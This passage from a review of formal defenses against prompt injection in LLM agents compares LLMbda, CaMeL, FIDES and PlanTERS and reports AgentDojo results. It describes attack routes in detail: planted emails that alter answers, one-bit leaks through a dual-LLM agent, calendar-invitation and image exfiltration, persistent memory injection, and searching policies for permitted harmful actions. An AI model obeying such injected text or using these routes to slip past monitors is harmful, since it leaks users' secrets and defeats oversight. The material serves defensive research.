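The noninterference theorem is probabilistic because a language model's output is partly random. It guarantees that changing the secrets does not change how likely each visible result is. It does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

A strictly noninterfering agent couldn't use a private calendar to answer meeting requests. LLMbda therefore lets programmers change a label explicitly, in a place that a reviewer can find and inspect. A second theorem limits the effect of such a change. For example, if a programmer marks untrusted data as trusted, the guarantee about secrets still holds.

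The researchers tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results are encouraging, though banking is only one of the benchmark's four task groups. The two successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because an attack can reach the benchmark's goal through an action that the developer's policies permit. Costa and colleagues found such cases in their own tests, including Slack messages that their rules allowed the agent to send.

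### What the proofs leave out

None of these proofs ensures that an answer is true. In the flight example, a planted email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong number, which the assistant will then send to the intended recipient. A planted email can also make the model return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues could have required outgoing messages to contain only trusted content, but then their agent couldn't have sent anyone a summary of a stranger's email. Their count of zero successful attacks excludes attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

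PlanTERS also does not cover hijacking that reveals no secret. An injection that made the mail assistant delete the calendar or send a fake invoice would pass its test. Even the meeting example is a kind of hijacking, because the agent sends Alice's calendar to someone who never requested a meeting. Relative security allows this because the same person could have requested one, but Alice might reasonably object.

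Explicit secrecy doesn't cover indirect signals. Dongol describes a dual-LLM agent that sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so each message passes a check based on tags. But if the quarantined model has also read Alice's private notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and each message then reveals one bit. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to close this channel, but Dongol didn't test it. Timing can also leak information, as it can with exact approval.

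All these designs depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo planted an attack in that kind of field. This was a fair way to test the checks, but it assumed the labels were right, and a real developer doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. Dongol similarly assumes that outsiders can't write to trusted sources, and warns that a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations isn't a trusted source. Google's Gemini leak began with such an invitation. Dongol also assumes that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can see. EchoLeak broke this assumption by putting an image in the answer.

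Finally, PlanTERS doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, such as the mail assistant as first described. These agents have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. FIDES lets the model choose each step as long as it bases the choice on trusted data, and LLMbda's theorem doesn't require a fixed plan either. A developer who wants PlanTERS's guarantee has to redesign the assistant to plan first, and give up tasks that can't work that way.

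### Narrowing the gaps

Work on execution integrity addresses hijacking more directly. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that separately checks who had the authority to choose each part of a tool call, to cause its exact effect, and to make the call happen at all. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The agent may use the name of the failed file from the log once trusted code has checked it. But the log's text can't determine which tool is used, trigger another attempt or count as an approval, even if it contains the word "approved". With the same system, the mail assistant could take an invoice number from a supplier's email, but the email couldn't authorize a payment.

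The system requires authorisation for patches, shell commands and database queries, because harmless-looking text can change what a program does. In 400 tests on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no call that got through without the required authority, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks (58%). The system doesn't judge whether a patch is good, or protect people who read untrusted text that the agent has copied, such as a comment on a bug report.

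Removing an agent's tools after it reads a web page doesn't stop Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory, because the saved instruction returns in a new session, when the agent has its tools back. Dongol modelled this attack and found that the guarantee holds again if loading the memory also counts as reading untrusted content and so removes the tools. But an assistant that loads its memory at the start of every session would then have almost no opportunity to use them.

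*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems and provides a version of AgentDojo for testing them, with the tools split among the agents. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run.

These designs also need adaptive tests, as Narisetty and colleagues have warned. The zero reported for FIDES came from a single kind of attack that predated FIDES. Rewording an email doesn't help an attacker get past a monitor that checks only labels. An adaptive attacker would do better to search the policies for a permitted action that serves their purpose, such as giving a false flight number, answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, or making a payment that only needs a plausible invoice.
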